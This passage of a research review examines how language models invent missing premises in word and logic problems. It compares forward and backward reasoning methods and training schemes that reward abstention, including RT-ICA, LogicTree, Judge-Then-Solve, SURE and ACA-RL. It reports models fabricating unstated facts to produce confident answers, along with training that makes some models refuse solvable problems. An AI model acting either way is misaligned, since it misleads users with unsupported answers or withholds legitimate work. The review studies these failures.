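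The training also changed what the models wrote. On questions with insufficient information, one model's average reply fell from 2,606 tokens to 349, as a short check of the premises replaced a long calculation. Calculations contain many predictable tokens, so removing them could by itself raise average entropy. Measuring entropy on complete problems as well, and at matching points in the replies, would help separate uncertainty about the premises from a change in style.

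### Guessing at unknown facts

Only some reasoning models guess more than non-reasoning models when they don't know a fact. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 left 81 factual questions unanswered, while the instruct model DeepSeek-V3 left 480. R1 correctly answered 11 percent of the questions that only it attempted. But they also cite a 2024 comparison by Jason Wei and others, in which OpenAI's o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

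Guessing at an unknown fact and inventing a premise are different failures, because better recall or a search tool could supply the fact but not the premise. A model could decline every question about an obscure fact and still assume that Quinn is 20, because the Trent problem looks like an arithmetic exercise rather than a test of knowledge.

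## Is the assumption of completeness built into working forward?

Liu and colleagues argue that forward reasoning has no built-in way to judge whether its premises are sufficient. On this view, CoT and ToT would fail on missing-premise problems no matter how well they were implemented.

A textbook forward-chaining program doesn't check whether its premises are complete, yet it stops when it lacks one it needs. Working forward without this check therefore doesn't require assuming completeness. The claim that the assumption is built in needs evidence that language models invent premises because they work forward. Liu and colleagues offer as evidence that a backward method does better.

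### Working back from the goal

Their method is called Reverse Thinking for Information Completeness Assessment, or RT-ICA. It has four steps:

1. Identify what the question asks for.
2. Work backward from the solution, listing the conditions it depends on, then what those conditions depend on, and so on.
3. Mark each condition as available (the problem states it), derivable (it follows from what the problem states) or missing.
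4. If any condition is missing, report the problem as incomplete and name what is missing.

If *A* is the available information and *G* is the goal, the missing information *M* is the smallest set of extra premises for which

*A* ∪ *M* ⊢ *G*.

In words, *A* and *M* together are enough to derive *G*.

On the Trent problem without Quinn's age, a model that followed these steps would produce a list like this:

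| Condition | Needed for | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trent is 5 years older than Jane | Trent's age | Available |
| Jane's age | Trent's age | Missing |
| Jane is 3 years younger than Quinn | Jane's age | Available |
| Quinn's age | Jane's age | Missing |

The procedure reports both ages as missing, although either one would be enough. *M* is defined as the smallest set, but no step in the procedure shortens the list.

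RT-ICA also involves some forward reasoning. To mark Jane's age as derivable in the complete problem, a model has to start from Quinn's age and subtract 3. The model uses the goal to identify what information it needs, then reasons forward from the premises to check whether they supply it.

### How well it detects gaps

Liu and colleagues tested three models on 105 problems from GSM8K, 52 of them with necessary information removed, and 101 from MATH, 39 of them incomplete. The models only had to judge whether information was missing, not solve the problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model called incomplete, first with the baseline prompt and then with RT-ICA. The last column is based on the assumption that every wrong verdict on a complete problem was a false alarm.

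| Model | Problems | Incomplete problems flagged | Complete problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | 30.8 → 82.7 | 41.5 → 37.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MATH | 20.5 → 59.0 | 19.4 → 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GSM8K | 84.6 → 92.3 | 22.6 → 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MATH | 60.5 → 79.4 | 17.7 → 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | GSM8K | 90.4 → 94.2 | 3.8 → 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | MATH | 61.5 → 76.9 | 6.5 → 1.6 |

With the baseline prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo flagged complete GSM8K problems more often than incomplete ones, so its verdicts were useless. RT-ICA made them informative, although the model still flagged more than a third of the complete problems. The two stronger models caught more incomplete problems and raised fewer false alarms, so RT-ICA didn't just make them more likely to say that something was missing. GPT-5 had less room to improve. It caught two more incomplete problems and raised one fewer false alarm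 on GSM8K, and caught six more and raised three fewer on MATH.

Some of the published figures conflict. DeepSeek-V3's last two scores on MATH imply an overall accuracy of about 91 percent, but the paper reports 87.1. A separate cost table lists an accuracy gain of 14.91 points for GPT-5, while the main results show overall gains of 2.86 points on GSM8K and 8.91 on MATH.

RT-ICA used about 2.3 times as many tokens as standard CoT prompting and took 1.8 times as long. Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of error:

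- The model flags a quantity as missing when the problem implies it, or when there is another way to reach the answer.
- The model detects a gap but describes it vaguely. On a motion problem, for example, it may report that "additional parameters are required" without mentioning speed, time or distance.
- The model loses track when the prerequisites go many levels deep, and its list becomes incomplete or inconsistent.

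The vague descriptions matter most when comparing backward reasoning with forward reasoning, because the main appeal of working backward is that it should identify what is missing.

### Does the gain come from the direction?

Liu and colleagues did not test ToT, and their evidence on CoT is unclear. They removed parts of RT-ICA and retested GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH to find out which parts matter. One row of the results is labelled "Forward Reasoning Only", but its three scores match those of the plain baseline exactly, so it is probably the same condition under another name. The baseline may have been a CoT prompt, since the cost comparison is with CoT, but the paper prints only the RT-ICA prompt.

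The two prompts also differ in more than direction, because RT-ICA makes the model go through the conditions one at a time and lets it label each one "missing". A forward prompt could include a similar check by telling the model to name the source of every input before each step. On the Trent problem, the model would then try to calculate Jane's age, look for Quinn's and find no source for it. If this prompt did as well as RT-ICA, the itemised check would explain the gain, rather than the direction. Another useful comparison would be with the simple prompt that Gu and colleagues tested, which asks for a check before any solving.

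The test with parts removed gives some idea of how much the backward steps contribute. These are the results on the 39 incomplete problems, converted from percentages:

| Version of the prompt | Incomplete problems caught |
|---|---|
| Full RT-ICA | 23 |
| Without the final detection of missing information | 21 |
| Without listing the conditions | 20 |
| Without checking whether conditions are derivable | 19 |
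| Without identifying the goal | 18 |
| Without restating the problem | 17 |
| Baseline | 8 |

Listing the conditions is the central backward step, but the model caught only three fewer incomplete problems without it. It caught six fewer without the restatement of the problem, which is neither a forward nor a backward step. With so few problems, differences of this size could be due to chance, and a model told to skip a step may have done it anyway. Still, every reduced version caught at least twice as many incomplete problems as the baseline. This is easier to explain if almost any structured examination of the problem helped than if the backward list were responsible for most of the gain.

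Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. If a model identifies prerequisites with accuracy *α* and checks their availability with accuracy *β*, they state that

*P*(false alarm) ≤ (1 − *α*)(1 − *β*).

The formula implies that a false alarm requires mistakes in both listing prerequisites and checking their availability, when either kind is sufficient. For a model that lists prerequisites perfectly, *α* is 1 and the bound is zero, even if half its availability checks are wrong. But a single wrong check is enough to mark a stated fact as missing. If a model listed all three premises of the complete Trent problem and checked each with 50 percent accuracy, independently of the others, it would raise a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

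### Asking what is missing

Models often notice that a premise is missing without a procedure for working backward, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it expressed doubts early in its chains of thought. If working forward prevented a model from questioning its premises, such doubts would be rare.

In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) tested a method that asks a model directly what information is missing, using questions about a passage. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, stated five times what information the passage lacked. A program picked the statement closest in meaning to the others, and GPT-4o checked whether that information was really absent. They compared this method with two simpler ones. In one, GPT-4o judged directly whether the passage was sufficient. In the other, a model either answered the question or replied "unanswerable".

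On questions about BBC news stories, the method judged sufficiency correctly 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for the better of the simpler methods. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that combine two passages, its lead was less than a percentage point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking "what is missing?", because the method also used several samples and a second model to check them. Still, the results show that a system can get better at judging completeness without tracing a chain of prerequisites. But a model has to consider what the question requires to name what a passage lacks, so the method may share the most useful part of backward reasoning.

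The method did worse than direct judgement on FaithEval, a set of passages with the answers removed, scoring 57.6 percent against 78.1. One question asked who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria, but the passage named only the companies that run the trains. GPT-4o accepted this as implying ownership. When Jain and Garimella told it to reject such inferences, the score rose to 90.2 percent. Part of that rise was automatic, because a stricter judge calls more questions unanswerable and all the FaithEval questions they used were unanswerable. But the example shows a problem that affects every method of this kind. RT-ICA has to decide what counts as "derivable", and a model that accepts weak inferences will miss gaps whichever way it reasons.

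### The same logic problems in both directions

Researchers have compared the two directions more directly on logic problems where the answer may be "unknown". In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a system in which an ordinary program carries out backward chaining and calls the language model PaLM 540B for four small tasks. The model checks whether a fact settles the current goal, finds rules whose conclusion matches the goal, splits the goal into the conditions those rules require, and checks whether a rule's conclusion affirms or denies the goal. If no chain of rules settles the goal within a set depth, the program returns "unknown".

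On proofs of up to five steps, with "unknown" among the possible answers, LAMBADA's accuracy was, in relative terms, 44 percent higher than CoT's and 56 percent higher than that of Selection-Inference, a system that uses a language model for forward chaining. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to forward systems having to find the right combination of facts and rules among many, with no natural point at which to stop searching. In one set of failures, 71 percent of Selection-Inference's attempts also contained duplicate conclusions.

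The researchers read 50 of the CoT chains that had reached a correct verdict on a provable or disprovable statement. Only 28 percent were sound, and the most common fault was an invented fact or rule. In one problem, the model had to decide whether the bear likes the cow. No premise was missing, and the statement follows in two steps, but the model wrote that it was already among the given facts and so used the conclusion as a premise.

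These results favour LAMBADA, but it differs from CoT in structure as well as direction. To test direction separately, Kazemi and colleagues wrote a backward version of the CoT prompt, whose worked examples ran from the goal to the premises. The two versions had similar overall accuracy. The backward prompt did better when every statement could be proved or disproved, but it did worse when some answers were "unknown" and produced much worse proofs overall. Because the model and the style of prompt stayed the same, this is the closest thing to a direct test of Liu and colleagues' claim. Reversing the chain did not help with the problems that lacked a definite answer.

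The errors also suggest that working forward doesn't make models treat every problem as solvable. If it did, they should have answered "unknown" too rarely on the problems that included unknowns. Instead, they gave that answer too often with both CoT and Selection-Inference, and more so than with LAMBADA. The model tested, PaLM, is old, and newer ones might behave differently. But PaLM was capable of inventing a missing premise, as it did with the vampire's fortune in BoardgameQA.

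*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) argues for forward search. Its program starts from a known fact and uses a language model to find rules that the fact could help trigger. If a rule has further conditions, the model identifies the facts still needed and looks for them among those given or already derived. If they aren't there, the program abandons that branch. It returns "unknown" when it has exhausted every branch or reached its limit of 80 steps.

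So a forward method can include the check that Liu and colleagues say forward reasoning lacks. The check is less useful than a backward one because it also finds missing facts for rules unrelated to the question. LogicTree discards these findings and shows the user only "unknown".

The researchers ran several methods on 1,790 problems from five collections and checked the proofs by hand. The accuracy columns give the percentage of problems with a valid proof.

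| Method | Direction | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Average steps, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | Forward | 72.0 | 73.6 | 4.4 |
| LAMBADA | Backward | 81.6 | 81.1 | 21.5 |
| ToT | Forward | 83.1 | 83.4 | 15.7 |
| LogicTree | Forward | 95.6 | 93.2 | 20.3 |

He and Roy designed the winning method and ran the competing methods themselves, which may have favoured their own. Even so, ToT and LAMBADA came within three points of each other, while two forward methods, CoT and LogicTree, were about 20 points apart. How a system organises its search seems to matter much more than whether it works forward or backward.

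In a closer look at 100 problems, LAMBADA, working backward, was better at choosing relevant premises, while ToT, working forward, was better at drawing correct conclusions from the premises it chose. He and Roy suggest that models infer better in the forward direction because most of their training text runs from premises to conclusions. They also argue that backward search has more paths to explore, counting *m* × *n* combinations when *m* rules lead to one required condition and *n* rules lead to another. That overstates the difference, since a program that settles the two conditions separately, as LAMBADA does, tries at most *m* + *n* rules.

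### Knowing the goal can encourage invention

He and Roy also found that the methods differed in how often they invented premises. In one of their examples, a model had to decide whether "the lion needs the lion" follows from a list of facts and rules. Under one rule, anything that is kind and sees the rabbit needs the lion. The lion is kind, but nothing in the problem implies that it sees the rabbit, so the answer is "unknown". The model wrote "The lion sees the rabbit" and answered "true".

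The invented fact is the condition that a backward search would have listed as missing. The same is true of PaLM's claim about the vampire's money. Both written chains run forward, but the choice of what to invent makes sense only if the goal influenced it, because nothing in a purely forward process would favor that fact over any other.

LogicTree with GPT-4o failed on 18 of 600 problems from one collection, and none of those failures involved an invented premise. He and Roy attribute this to giving the goal only to the part of the system that compares it with each new fact, and not to the parts that select rules and derive facts. If they are right, giving a model the goal makes it more likely to invent premises, and a method that starts from the goal could make the problem worse.

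LogicTree did not test a version in which every part was given the goal, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The part that derives facts is also under strict instructions: it receives one rule and a few facts, must not add information, and may reply "None". Those instructions might have prevented it from inventing facts even if it had been given the goal. The strictness also has a drawback, because LogicTree assumes that the problem states every premise. On a question about weekly earnings that doesn't mention the length of a week, a system like this could report a missing premise where a reader would see none.

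### Recovering the missing premise

Abduction means finding a premise that would make a known conclusion follow. In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) built a system that combines abduction with forward reasoning. They removed one premise from a proof and gave the system the conclusion and the remaining premises. A forward step combines two statements into a third. A backward step takes a conclusion and one statement and generates another statement that would complete the argument. For example, from "Stealing is wrong" and the conclusion "Taking your neighbour's bicycle without asking is wrong", a backward step might produce "Taking your neighbour's bicycle without asking is stealing".

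The table shows how often each kind of search recovered the missing premise in proofs about elementary science and in proofs about everyday conduct.

| Search | Science | Everyday conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0% | 0% |
| Backward only | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 39% | 13% |
| Both, with validation | 14% | 2% |

The zeros are the best support for Liu and colleagues' view. A necessary premise doesn't follow from the others, so sound forward reasoning can't produce it. But this limit doesn't explain why a model would make something up.

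Validation checks each backward step by running it forward, to see whether the new statement and the old one lead to the conclusion. It removed many premises that matched the missing one, but it also removed a lot of bad reasoning. Human judges rated 40 percent of the system's steps as valid without this check and 73 percent with it, so the backward steps were unreliable on their own.

A model can also guess a missing premise without working forward or backward. Sprague and colleagues trained a model to write the premise directly, without search, and it recovered 56 percent of the science premises. It still recovered 32 percent when they withheld the conclusion, which should have made the task impossible. The model had evidently learned what missing premises in this collection tend to look like, just as a model may learn that 20 is a likely age in a word problem.

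Abduction can be solved trivially by assuming the conclusion. Sprague and colleagues say this solution is hard to rule out because no clear principle determines what counts as a basic premise. Liu and colleagues' definition of *M* allows the same solution. Adding "Trent is 32" to the incomplete problem is enough to derive Trent's age, and no set of missing premises could be smaller.

In this research the system knows the conclusion, while the user who asks for Trent's age does not. Liu and colleagues cite *Fill in the Blank* (Deb, Oza and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models find backward reasoning harder, but the same difference limits what one can learn from it. Deb and colleagues removed a number from a word problem, gave the model the original answer and asked for the missing number. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.8 percent on the ordinary problems to 38.6 percent on these,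 and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 58.4 to 10.8 percent.

In the Trent version of this task, the model would be told that Trent is 32 and have to find Quinn's age. The problem is complete, since 32 − 5 + 3 = 30. Much of the difficulty also came from the wording. When Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo first rewrite the problem with *x* in place of the blank and the answer as a stated fact, its accuracy rose to 36.1 percent. Some failures had little to do with direction. In one problem, a mother dresses three quarters of her octuplets in purple and a blank fraction in blue, so the blank must be a quarter. Of the 50 failed problems that the researchers examined, ten could be solved from the question alone. The results show that 2023 models handled an unfamiliar format badly, but they don't show whether the models could list what a question requires.

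More recent work suggests that models also invent premises when a problem is complete. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind RT-ICA, selects 171 mathematics problems that are easier to solve backward. GPT-5 still failed some of them, and the errors of large commercial models included unverified assumptions, such as treating two line segments as equal without proof. The problems were complete, so the models did not need these added premises. The researchers argue that working from the goal reduces the need for such guesses when the steps are reversible. That may be true for problems chosen because they suit backward reasoning.

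When Quinn's age is missing and Trent's is unknown, working backward can identify the kind of fact required but not its value. The model can then request Quinn's age or give a conditional answer. If it supplies the age itself, it has fabricated a premise, and the backward search has only helped select which one. Sprague and colleagues' system generates up to 40 candidate premises at each backward step and cannot test whether they are true. For example, given the false conclusion that grass and a cow are both plants, and the fact that plants are living things, it can produce "Grass and a cow are both living things" and continue the proof.

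## How does training create the assumption, and can it remove it?

A model's training shapes what it does when Quinn's age is missing, whether it works forward or backward. Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems that all have answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

### Why answering always pays

Suppose a correct answer to a complete problem gets a reward of 1, and any other response, including abstaining, gets 0. Let *u* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is incomplete, and *p* the probability that the model answers correctly if the problem is complete. Answering then has an expected reward of (1 − *u*)*p* and abstaining has 0, so the model should answer however doubtful the problem looks. If every training problem is solvable, *u* is also always 0, and the model loses no reward by never checking for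 missing premises.

Now suppose the developer adds incomplete problems and pays 1 for abstaining on them. Abstaining earns *u* on average, which is more than answering earns if

*u* > *p* / (1 + *p*).

A model that solves 90 percent of complete problems should then abstain once the chance of a gap passes 47 percent.

A single training step shows how abstention declines. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, (*r* − μ)/σ, where *r* is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that only correct answers are rewarded, and that of eight attempts two are correct, five are wrong and one abstains. The correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58, so training discourages the abstention as much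 as a wrong answer. But the seven attempts that gave an answer have an average advantage of +0.08, so answering becomes more common.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answers are correct. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering is worthwhile only if the answer's chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2). An answer that is 80 percent likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70 percent likely to be right loses 0.2.

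This penalty would help with the Trent problem only if the model's confidence reflected the missing age.

Kalai and colleagues mainly criticise the tests developers use to compare models. They examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score on such tests has a reason to train a model to guess. Vempala, a co-author, calls this work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The work shows what behaviour the incentives favour, but experiments are needed to find out how far real models behave that way.

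Rewards may not be the only source of the habit. In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also trace the habit to next-word prediction, the first stage of training. Even training on error-free text leads a model to make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The text may also teach a model to expect solvable problems, since printed exercises nearly always have answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

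### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how answer-only rewards affect abstention. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply on 30 percent of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP before training and on 8 percent afterwards. The other three models ended at 1 percent or less.

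In one of their examples, a set of consecutive positive integers is written on a blackboard. Someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? In the original problem, the integers start at 1, so the answer is 7. When that premise was missing, a model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37, which is correct for 18 integers, but the problem doesn't specify how many there are.

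The researchers then repeated the training with 10 percent of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Model | UMWP refusals, solvable problems only | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, solvable problems only | GSM8K accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
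| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model hardly changed when unanswerable questions made up 10 percent of its training problems, but at 30 percent its average refusal rate on such questions reached about 90 percent.

This is half of the matched comparison needed to separate the effect of long chains from the effect of the training problems. Both versions of each model had the same starting point and training method, and both wrote out their reasoning. Only a tenth of their training problems differed. The other half of the comparison would use models that answer directly, which Shi and colleagues didn't train.

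The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that working forward causes the failure. On the blackboard problem, the model trained on the mixture worked forward from the premises. It wrote equations for the sum and the average, substituted one into the other, found that two unknowns remained, and answered "I don't know".

Some of the improvement may come from wording. The scoring accepted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that wrote "cannot be determined" or gave a formula was counted as failing to refuse. Training on the mixture taught the models which phrase to use. The training problems were also imperfect. OpenAI's o3-mini made them by editing solvable ones. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged about 87 percent to be properly unanswerable.

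Shi and colleagues also claim that their models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. Their evidence is that refusals on unanswerable factual questions rose too, in one case from 9 to 99 percent. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical or scientific problems, so a model that had learned to refuse almost any question without a calculation would have done just as well.

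A later experiment shows that training on solvable problems alone doesn't always make models worse at handling missing premises. Tong and colleagues trained models this way, then scored them on their 100-point Missing-Premise Benchmark. Qwen3-8B fell from 22.8 to 8.7, and Qwen3-14B from 29.2 to 5.3. Both had first gone through supervised training on the researchers' own synthetic data, so their starting scores don't describe untouched models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no such preparation, and its score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2. It almost never abstained to begin with, so its score had little room to fall.

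Tong and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on UMWP with an instruction that offered "I don't know" as a reply, almost the same as the one Shi and colleagues used. The model's refusal score was 73 percent before the answer-only training and 74 percent after it. In this model, the training seems to have changed the default behavior but not the ability to abstain. Shi and colleagues found much lower refusal rates, so inviting a model to abstain doesn't always get it to do so.

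### What fifty replies can teach

A model can also pick up the habit by imitation. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to formulas with undefined letters, then tested it on GSM8K problems with and without a deleted premise. The trained model wrote longer replies to both kinds of problem than the original model did, and it abstained less often. Its replies were also longer for incomplete problems than for complete ones, a difference the original model didn't show. The training used no reward, so a developer can pass on the failure just by training a model on another model's chains of thought.

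The test doesn't show how R1 acquired the habit, or which feature of its replies caused the harm. R1 had abstained on only 6 percent of the formulas, so nearly all 50 replies were probably very long and did not abstain. Training further copies on long replies that abstained, and on short ones that did not, would have separated the effect of length from the effect of not abstaining. Fan and colleagues' suspicion about weak limits on length is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' account, since the first explains why the chains are long and the second why they end in an answer.

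### Asking the model to check first

If training has only changed a model's default, an instruction might change it back. Gu and colleagues told two reasoning models to check before reasoning that they had all the necessary information, to state anything missing or ambiguous, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. They compared this prompt with ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, and with their own training method, Judge-Then-Solve.

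| Model and method | Detected the gap | Abstained | Complete problems refused | Complete problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| With the check-first prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on the mixture | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| After Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
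| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| With the check-first prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on the mixture | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| After Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

The prompt roughly tripled abstention in both models and did about as well as the ordinary reinforcement learning. Since it didn't change the models' weights, they must already have been able to abstain on many of the problems they had been answering. Most of the gain came from the models abstaining more often when they detected a missing premise. In the DeepSeek model, detection rose by 11 points and abstention by 34.

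The prompt also cut the average reply to an incomplete question from 2,606 tokens to 715 in the DeepSeek model and from 2,839 to 960 in the Qwen model. Because the prompt included instructions both to check for necessary information and to answer briefly, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't settle whether the direction of reasoning matters, because checking for necessary information may involve some working backward.

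Asking the model to express its uncertainty in words works less well. When Tong and colleagues tried this prompt with Qwen3-8B, it scored 9.6 on their benchmark, barely above the 8.7 of the model trained only on solvable problems. A model that has already assumed Quinn's age may have no uncertainty to express, whereas an instruction to check the premises directs it to the missing information.

### Judging before solving

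Judge-Then-Solve makes the check a fixed part of every reply. The model first writes a short block in which it reviews the given information, looks for gaps and labels the question answerable or unanswerable. If it chooses "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem as usual.

Gu and colleagues began by training the models on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning with a reward in four parts:

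- a format reward for following the structure
- a consistency reward of 1 if what the model does matches its label
- a task reward of 1 for a correct answer to a complete problem or for abstaining on an incomplete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete one, and 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer
- a small length reward, between −0.1 and 0.1, which applies only to failures and favours shorter replies to incomplete problems and longer replies to complete ones.

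Because refusing a complete problem scores −1, a model that solves 90 percent of complete problems should abstain only when it is at least 66 percent sure that something is missing. Under the rule that Shi and colleagues used, the threshold would be 47 percent. The task reward therefore discourages needless refusals fairly strongly.

Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention to 88.5 percent in the DeepSeek model and 72.4 percent in the Qwen model. Once either model had detected a gap, it abstained more than 99 percent of the time. The DeepSeek model also detected nearly twice as many gaps as before, but the Qwen model detected no more than it had with the check-first prompt. Training therefore only made the Qwen model more likely to abstain after detecting a gap, and the model still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. Working forward could still be responsible for some of those misses.

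On complete problems, correct answers fell from 91.8 to 86.8 percent in the DeepSeek model and from 97.5 to 93.4 percent in the Qwen model. The loss came from refusals. When the trained models answered, they were right about 94 and 99 percent of the time, slightly more often than before. The task reward alone can't explain the refusals, because ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward led to very few. More likely causes are the examples at the start or the requirement to give a verdict before trying to solve anything, since some complete problems look incomplete until the solver has worked out an intermediate value.

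Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so part of the difference between methods may be luck. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they also tested the models on 450 hard, solvable problems, allowing eight attempts at each. One model solved two more problems than before and the other solved five more, so practice at abstaining had evidently not made them give up on hard problems.

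### Stopping once the gap is found

Tsvilodub and colleagues let the model reason freely and penalise whatever it writes after it has noticed a gap. Their reward, called SURE, is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *c* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the chain, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence mentions any, the last term is zero. Suppose a model notices in sentence 5 that Quinn's age is missing and eventually abstains. It earns 0.63 if the chain runs to 20 sentences and 0.92 if it stops after 6.

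As a side effect, the formula gives a wrong reply to an incomplete problem a higher reward if the reply never mentions the gap. If the model makes up Quinn's age without mentioning that it is missing, the chain earns 0.5. A 20-sentence chain that mentions the gap in sentence 5 and then makes up an age anyway earns only 0.125. A correct abstention still always earns more than either.

The researchers applied SURE to three reasoning models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using training data in which about 60 percent of the questions were unanswerable. Abstention rose by an average of 14.7 percent according to their abstract, but by 17.5 percentage points according to the main text. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and chains of thought became 44 percent shorter.

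They also trained the same models on the same data with two simpler rewards, one for accuracy alone and one that also penalized every token beyond a set length. In the table below, the first two columns of results cover the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding questions that are subjective or have false premises. The lengths cover all four models on the full set of unanswerable test questions.

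| Reward | Abstained when unanswerable | Correct when answerable | Tokens per chain, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 72% | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | 85% | 69% | 1,170 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 84% | 64% | 243 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 |

The accuracy-only reward produced the largest rise in abstention on these questions while barely shortening the chains. It works like the usual reward for reasoning models, except that abstaining counts as correct when the question is unanswerable. A model can therefore reason at length about an incomplete problem and still abstain, so weak limits on length can't be the main reason models give unsupported answers. Compared with this reward, SURE shortens reasoning without losing accuracy on these answerable questions.

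SURE training may harm performance on complete problems more than these averages suggest. The appendix lists the three smaller models' accuracy on complete problems as 92 to 95 percent early in the training and 72 to 76 percent at the end. If both sets of figures come from the same test, as the caption indicates, the later training lowered accuracy considerably. In a separate check, one SURE-trained model also refused 18 percent of the questions it should have answered, compared with 33 percent for a method that uses a probe on the model's activations to cut the chain of thought short.

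### Rewarding questions and formulas

Tong and colleagues rank five types of reply to an incomplete problem, whereas the methods described so far treat abstention as the only right one. Their method, ACA-RL (short for ask, condition, abstain), gives a reward of 1 for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for a conditional answer, 0.3 for plain abstention, −0.3 for a stated assumption and −1 for a silent hallucination. About 30 percent of the training problems lack a premise. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model with IDK-RL, their name for the rule that Shi and colleagues used, which rewards only "I don't know" when a problem is incomplete.

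| Missing-Premise Benchmark score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Answer-only training | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| IDK-RL | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| ACA-RL | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

Both methods that used incomplete problems did far better than answer-only training, and the difference between them was much smaller. This fits the explanation that training only on solvable problems creates the habit. A model that always refused would score 50, so ACA-RL's 51.7 on Qwen3-8B is consistent with a model that mostly refuses. Tong and colleagues report that abstention appeared early in training, while conditional answers and questions increased more slowly. Refusing is easier to learn because the same sentence fits every incomplete problem, whereas a useful question has to name what the particular problem is missing.

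The share of incomplete problems in training matters a great deal. In shorter runs with Qwen3-8B, the researchers varied this share and measured its effect on complete problems as well as incomplete ones. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition.

| Incomplete problems in training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
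| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Moving from 30 to 50 percent raised the benchmark score by 9 points and lowered the scores on both sets of complete problems by 8. In the full-length runs at 30 percent, ACA-RL lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 2.4 points relative to answer-only training, while IDK-RL lowered it by 5.8. This smaller loss is a more convincing advantage for ACA-RL than its 3-point lead on the benchmark, because the researchers designed the benchmark's scale to favour the replies that ACA-RL rewards.

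The source of the incomplete problems also mattered. With the same amount of data, training on problems made by an older method of deleting conditions gave a benchmark score of 15.4, while training on Shi and colleagues' problems gave 47.4. Tong and colleagues' own problems gave the highest score, 51.7, but they came from the same procedure as the benchmark, so the model was trained on the kind of gap that the test contained.

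### When most problems are complete

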